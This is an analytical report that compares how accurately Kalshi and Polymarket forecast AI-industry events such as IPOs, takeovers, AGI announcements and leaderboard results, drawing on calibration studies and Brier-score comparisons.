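A trader who thought an Anthropic takeover almost impossible could have bought No at about 64 cents and collected $1 a year later, a return of 56%. The equivalent return on OpenAI was 41%. These returns were more likely due to a lack of traders than to fees or the inconvenience of locking up money for a year. If few people were trading, a displayed price of 36% did not mean anyone could buy many No contracts at 64 cents. Polymarket charged no fee on such contracts at the time, and the returns are far too high to be explained by the year's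 wait.

By early November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made a takeover by the end of December very unlikely. If neither company is bought, the two forecasts will have a Brier score of about 0.11. A forecaster who had given each takeover a 3% chance would score 0.0009.

### Stock market listings

In February and June 2026, Kalshi's traders considered Anthropic and OpenAI equally likely to go public first. *Anthropic Will Have IPO Before OpenAI Kalshi Says* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that by 14 September Anthropic was at 93% and OpenAI at 11%. McIntyre wrote that the figures need not add up to 100, which is true of prices because the displayed figures can include part of the gap between bid and ask. But only one company can be first, so the two probabilities can't total more than 100%. Scaling the figures down to that total gives Anthropic about 89%.

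Polymarket's closest contract was *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* On 4 November, it showed a 2% chance that Anthropic would not list by the end of 2027. The company had filed its registration statement (S-1) and expected to begin presenting the shares to investors in mid-November. The favourite outcome was a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion, compared with $965 billion in a private funding round in May.

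The same page listed that favourite outcome at both 65.5%, the midpoint of the bid and the ask, and 68%, the ask. Such gaps add up across the market, and a trader who bought Yes on all eight outcomes would have paid about $1.14 for a guaranteed $1. Traders had put only $319,000 into the market in eleven weeks, so the prices were a rough guide to the valuation.

Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices were for different questions but were consistent with each other, since Anthropic could be almost certain to go public by the end of 2027 and still do so after OpenAI. In December 2025, Kubinec reported a forecast of a 33% chance that OpenAI would go public by the end of 2026, without naming an exchange. Neither price covers that forecast.

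### Will OpenAI announce AGI?

Polymarket and Kalshi have nearly matching contracts on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI. Polymarket's pays if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December 2026 that the company has created AGI. Its price was 12% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026). Kalshi's contracts were at 15% for before 2027, 26% for before 2028 and 44% for before 2030 in early April, according to *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* from the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare.

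The gap between 15% and 12% is probably due only to the passage of time. If the chance of an announcement was the same every day, a 15% chance on 3 April would have fallen to just under 12% by 3 June, because two of the nine months had passed without one. These prices are not evidence that traders on the two exchanges disagreed.

Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone to verify the outcome, while Polymarket relies mainly on OpenAI but also accepts a consensus of credible reporting. ClearMarket gave Polymarket's terms a C for clarity, partly because they don't explain what happens if the sources conflict. If an OpenAI executive said in an interview that the latest model was, in her view, AGI, and newspapers reported this as an announcement, Yes holders would have a stronger case on Polymarket than on Kalshi.

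Despite the title that Solflare gives Kalshi's contract, neither exchange is forecasting when OpenAI will achieve AGI. OpenAI could build it and avoid the word, or use the word early. The chance of an announcement is

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Suppose one trader thinks OpenAI has a 40% chance of building AGI by the deadline, a 25% chance of announcing it if it does, and a 3% chance of announcing it even if it doesn't. She would put the chance of an announcement at about 12%. Another trader would reach about the same figure if he thought AGI had only a 5% chance of arriving, with an 80% chance of an announcement if it did and an 8% chance of a premature one. They disagree widely about AGI but have no reason to trade with each other, so nobody can tell from the price which of them is right about it.

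Even as a forecast of the announcement, the price may be too high, because correcting it ties up money. A trader who thinks 12% is too much has to pay 88 cents for a No contract and wait until the end of the year to collect $1. A trader who thinks it is too little pays only 12 cents. If p is the price, r the annual return available elsewhere and T the number of years to the deadline, buying No is worthwhile only when the trader's own estimate is below

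1 − (1 − p) × (1 + r)^T

With a return of 4% a year and no fees, Kalshi's April prices give these thresholds:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price of Yes | Buying No pays only if the true chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15% | 12.5% |
| Before 2028 | 26% | 21% |
| Before 2030 | 44% | 35% |

The effect grows with the time left until a contract resolves and with the return that traders expect elsewhere. On Polymarket's 12% contract in June, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would buy No if she thought the chance of Yes was below 10%, while one who expected to earn 20% would buy it only if he thought the chance was about 2% or less. An exchange can offset much of this effect by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi has done, so Kalshi's long-dated prices may be less inflated than they appear in the table.

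Kubinec noted that the odds of OpenAI announcing AGI by 2030 declined slowly during 2025. The odds on a contract with a fixed deadline should usually fall as time passes without the event, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean traders became more sceptical about AI.

Thin trading makes a high price harder to correct. Traders had put about $78,000 into Polymarket's contract by June. Someone who believed the true chance was 7% could expect to gain about 5 cents on each No contract before fees. To make $1,000, she would need 20,000 contracts, which would cost $17,600, more than a fifth of all the money traded by then. Buying that many would probably lower the price of Yes well before she finished, reducing her profit on the rest.

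## What the calibration evidence shows

No known study scores Kalshi and Polymarket on matched AI questions. The large accuracy studies cover elections, sport, economic data and cryptocurrency prices, and AI may be harder to forecast than most of these. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where users don't bet money, the crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects but 0.237 on AI, barely better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus later reported an AI score of 0.207.

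### Calibration by subject and time to settlement

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. For each subject and each length of time before settlement, he fitted the equation

logit(chance of Yes) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x))

If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match the observed frequencies. A slope b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, so favourites are underpriced and long shots overpriced. For Kalshi's political contracts between two days and a week before settlement, the slope was 1.83. With a at 0, a price of 70% at that slope corresponds to a chance of about 83%.

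| Slope b (1 is ideal) | Kalshi, average | Polymarket, average | Kalshi, over a month ahead | Polymarket, over a month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.61 | 1.45 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sport | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.07 |

The averages leave out the last three hours, when Polymarket's timestamps are unreliable. Polymarket is closer to 1 in every row, but the exchanges listed different contracts, and thousands of trades can depend on one event. When Le accounted for trades that shared an event on Kalshi, the margins of error grew about fiftyfold.

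None of the six subjects the study uses for Kalshi covers technology, and Polymarket's technology launches fall under "Other", which Le left out of the comparison. This makes it hard to use the study to correct an AI price. For example, Kalshi's April price for an AGI announcement before 2027 was 15%. The true chance would be about 5% if that contract behaved like Kalshi's long-dated political ones, and about 16% if it behaved like the entertainment ones, which have a slope of 0.96.

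*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis on 188,509 resolved Polymarket markets, found prices too close to 50% in every subject, and more so at longer horizons. The overall distortion was mild, with a calibration slope of 1.11 (1 would mean no distortion). Some of the detail is uncertain because the results for two of the time bands lost statistical significance once the analysis treated related markets as a group. Still, the direction is consistent with the cost of tying up money, which would keep the price of a long shot like the AGI contract too high.

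Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good Brier score. Of the six subjects on Kalshi in Le's data, politics had the worst calibration, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points, but the best Brier score, 0.119. Sports had an average error of only 0.8 points but the worst Brier score, 0.185. Political prices often moved a long way toward the correct outcome, though not far enough, while many sports prices were correctly near 50% because either side could win.

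### The 2024 election

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign. The share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance was 78% on Kalshi, 67% on Polymarket, and 93% on PredictIt, a smaller exchange that limits how much each trader can stake.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the exchanges. A price of 51% on the right outcome counts as beating chance, just as a price of 99% does. Polymarket also listed a larger number of niche contracts, such as bets on a candidate's exact winning margin or on whether the candidate would say a particular word. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer significant once Clinton and Huang accounted for the types of market on each.

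Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, avoided this problem by comparing prices for the same contests on the same days, mostly in the final month. These are their average Brier scores:

| Contests | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | 0.185 | 0.166 |
| Seven battleground states | 0.182 | 0.167 |
| All 56 state and district presidential contests | 0.041 | 0.040 |
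| 19 Senate races | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Nine governor races | 0.100 | 0.108 |
| 16 House districts | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| Control of the House | 0.264 | 0.261 |

Polymarket did better in four of the seven rows, but only its first two leads are large, and both depend on Donald Trump's victory. Polymarket's average price for that victory was 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's. If Kamala Harris had won, Kalshi would have scored better with the same average prices, at about 0.33 to Polymarket's 0.35. On Polymarket, one trader had also built a position of more than $30 million on Trump, and Crane and Strumpf didn't estimate how much of the gap he caused. Kalshi supplied the trading data for their paper, but there is little sign that this helped Kalshi in the comparison.

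PredictIt's ranking depended heavily on the method. It came first by Clinton and Huang's count, but Crane and Strumpf gave it a Brier score of 0.219 on the national race, the worst of the five betting markets they compared.

### Changing the mix of questions

The accuracy site Brier.fyi links markets on the same question across Kalshi, Polymarket, Metaculus and the play-money exchange Manifold. In *Calibration City*, the site's pseudonymous developer, wasabipesto, reported that Kalshi led by only a few percent across 931 linked markets and that no platform was best on every topic.

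Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, used Brier.fyi's data to defend Hypermind, a rival play-money exchange. He took 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets that had close counterparts on other platforms and scored each at the midpoint of its duration. Polymarket did better, scoring 0.165 against Kalshi's 0.199 (lower is better). When he reweighted both samples to match Hypermind's mix of topics, mainly politics and economics, Kalshi moved slightly ahead, at 0.151 against 0.155. The reweighting helped Kalshi because its weakest categories made up 44% of its own sample but only 9% of Hypermind's.

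In science, technology and health, the category closest to AI, Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192. The gap is large, but it is based on roughly 28 Polymarket markets and 37 Kalshi ones, which were not necessarily about the same events, so it is at most a weak reason to prefer Polymarket on AI.

Kalshi rejects accuracy rankings like Clinton and Huang's. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, its head of media relations, Jack Such, called calibration "the true way to measure accuracy" and said that Kalshi was almost perfect by that standard. Servan-Schreiber calculates a smaller average calibration error for Kalshi than for Polymarket, 1.6 points against 2.0. But 88% of the 347,373 Kalshi markets he included had prices between 45% and 50%, mostly on short, repeating contracts that were close to coin flips. When markets in that price range are excluded, Kalshi's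 error falls to 0.7 points and Polymarket's rises to 2.6. Kalshi is well calibrated, as Such says, but that alone doesn't make its forecasts informative.

### Why late prices look so accurate

In April 2026, one analyst collected 7,661 resolved Polymarket markets, about 2,000 of which had enough price history to score at fixed times. Those 2,000 had a Brier score of 0.025 one day before settlement and 0.042 thirty days before. The sample left out questions with several possible answers, such as which company will lead the Arena leaderboard.

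Even a sample of this size included only 29 markets priced between 65% and 75%, and 28 of them paid out. If each had independently had a 70% chance of paying out, the probability of at least 28 doing so would be less than one in a thousand. Either favourites were badly underpriced or many of the 29 depended on the same events.

In August 2026, Kalshi released a study by its own researchers of 2.24 million resolved markets, according to *Event contract data used as probability gauge, Kalshi study finds* (Srinivasan, 2026). Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reported a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Kalshi was trying to win over Wall Street at the time, so it had an interest in a favorable result, although the underlying data are public. The study found that Kalshi was most accurate on elections and economic indicators.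 Independent research published by the Federal Reserve supports the finding on economic indicators. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) concluded that Kalshi's prices are a valuable benchmark for economic expectations, but they did not study AI.

Kalshi's score of 0.02 and Polymarket's 0.025 don't show that Kalshi is more accurate, because they cover different questions and were measured at different times. Bell's *Live analysis of prediction market accuracy*, which tracks both exchanges on politics, gives a combined score of 0.08 one day before elections. That score is probably higher because contested elections are harder to predict than the average contract.

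Late prices would overstate the exchanges' forecasting skill even more on questions about the AI leaderboard. If Google won in November 2026, Polymarket's price of 97.25% six days before the deadline would score 0.0008, but anyone who looked at Arena that day could have made nearly the same forecast.

### How to score AI questions fairly

A fair comparison of the two exchanges would work like this:

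1. Match contracts by event, deadline and settlement rules, which rules out pairing a named model with a whole company.
2. Choose a time before settlement in advance, such as 30 days, and record both prices at the same moment.
3. Use the midpoint of the bid and the ask, and drop pairs where the gap between them is very wide.
4. Square the difference between each price and the outcome, then average the results by event, so that Polymarket's eight Gemini 3 contracts count only once.

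Suppose Kalshi's midpoint for OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of 2026 is 15%, and Polymarket's on the same day is 13%. If no announcement comes, Kalshi scores 0.15² = 0.0225 and Polymarket scores 0.13² = 0.0169, so Polymarket's score is lower, and therefore better, by 0.0056. If OpenAI does announce AGI, Kalshi scores 0.7225 and Polymarket 0.7569, so Kalshi's score is better by 0.0344, about six times as much. The actual prices on record can't be compared this way because they are two months apart.

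One such result would show almost nothing about which exchange forecasts better. Even if 13% were exactly right, Polymarket's expected advantage would be only 0.02² = 0.0004 per question, while chance would typically shift the difference between the two scores by about 0.013. It would take roughly 4,500 independent pairs like this one to distinguish the advantage clearly from luck. If the exchanges were 10 points apart, about 180 pairs would be enough, but Asterisk found only a few dozen AI markets on the two exchanges combined.

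### The leaderboard record against a simple guess

The monthly leaderboard markets are the best candidates for a matched comparison, but a simple rule predicts them well. Picking the previous month's winning company was right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026, based on Polymarket's results.

A forecaster who gave the previous winner an 86% chance every month would have had a Brier score of about 0.12 on that company's contract. Prices a month before settlement would need a lower score to show that traders had information that the rule doesn't use. This test is slightly demanding because the 86% was set with hindsight. Too few month-ahead prices survive to run it for either exchange.

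On longer forecasts, traders seem to have done somewhat better than the rule. In December 2025, Polymarket traders put the chance that Google would lead at the end of March at 74%. Google did not lead then, and the forecast scored 0.55. Someone who was certain that Google would keep its lead would have scored 1.

Even a complete set of prices could not show which exchange was more accurate, because the leader changed only twice in 14 months. Suppose one exchange had priced the previous winner at 85% every month and the other at 92%. With two changes, the exchange at 85% would have the better (lower) Brier score, 0.123 against 0.126, but with only one change the exchange at 92% would win, 0.066 against 0.073. A single model launch a few weeks earlier or later could reverse the ranking. Two changes in 14 months are consistent with a true monthly rate anywhere from about 2% to 43%, so it isn't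 clear which of these two exchanges would have had the better prices.

Asterisk found that heavier trading went with greater accuracy only in markets lasting 90 days or more. It found no significant relationship in shorter ones, such as the monthly contracts in their final weeks, so Polymarket's much larger trading volume in these markets doesn't establish that it was more accurate.

### Are AI markets inefficient?

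In July 2025, some members of the forum LessWrong argued that markets on AI progress are inefficient, meaning that their prices don't reflect everything the public knows. OpenAI had just announced that one of its models had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Shortly before the announcement, traders had put the chance of an AI winning gold at about 26%, down from 50% a week earlier.

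The critics thought this was far too low. A publicly available Google model could already earn about 30% of the marks on the same problems, and they argued that once models can do part of a test, they can usually do the rest soon after. They thought traders were misled by how impressive a gold medal is for a human.

Others in the discussion defended the price. They argued that gold was still a big jump because it required more than 80% of the marks. The contract also depended on a company attempting the Olympiad and announcing the result, so it was reasonable for the price to fall as weeks passed without news of an attempt. OpenAI's progress was private, and an efficient market need not reflect what only a company's employees know. This defence is fairly convincing, but it doesn't show that 26% was the right price.

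The odds appear to come from Manifold, whose play currency the participants mentioned when they discussed their own bets, so they can't be counted against Kalshi or Polymarket. Traders using real money might have corrected a mistake faster, but Polymarket's 97% price for a new Gemini Pro by the end of July 2026 was a large error in the opposite direction. Together, the two cases don't suggest that traders consistently underestimate AI progress.

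The 2024 election provides better evidence of inefficiency. Contracts on Harris and Trump should together have cost $1, but Good Authority reports that they did not on 62 of the 65 days before the vote. Some of those gaps may have been too small to profit from after fees. Clinton told DL News that daily price changes on different exchanges were largely unrelated, which suggested to him that traders were reacting to each other more than to political news. Crane and Strumpf found that Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices stayed close together, and 2.4 points is about the difference that trading costs alone could sustain. Their finding is compatible with Clinton's, because prices can stay within a few points of each other while their small daily movements are mostly noise.

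Similar prices on Polymarket and Kalshi also don't independently confirm a forecast. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied which of nine betting platforms moved first during the election, and credited Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair with nearly 85% of the price discovery. Kalshi's share became noticeable within weeks after it launched election contracts. If Kalshi's traders also watch Polymarket's AI prices, the two exchanges' prices could match even though only one group of traders had assessed the question.

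One participant in the LessWrong discussion tried to profit from the supposed inefficiency by betting on rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The price didn't move when xAI's Grok 4 scored well, so he grew suspicious and read the rules. The contract counted only entries eligible for a prize, with no internet access and about $50 of computing per attempt. Grok 4 didn't qualify, so he sold his position.
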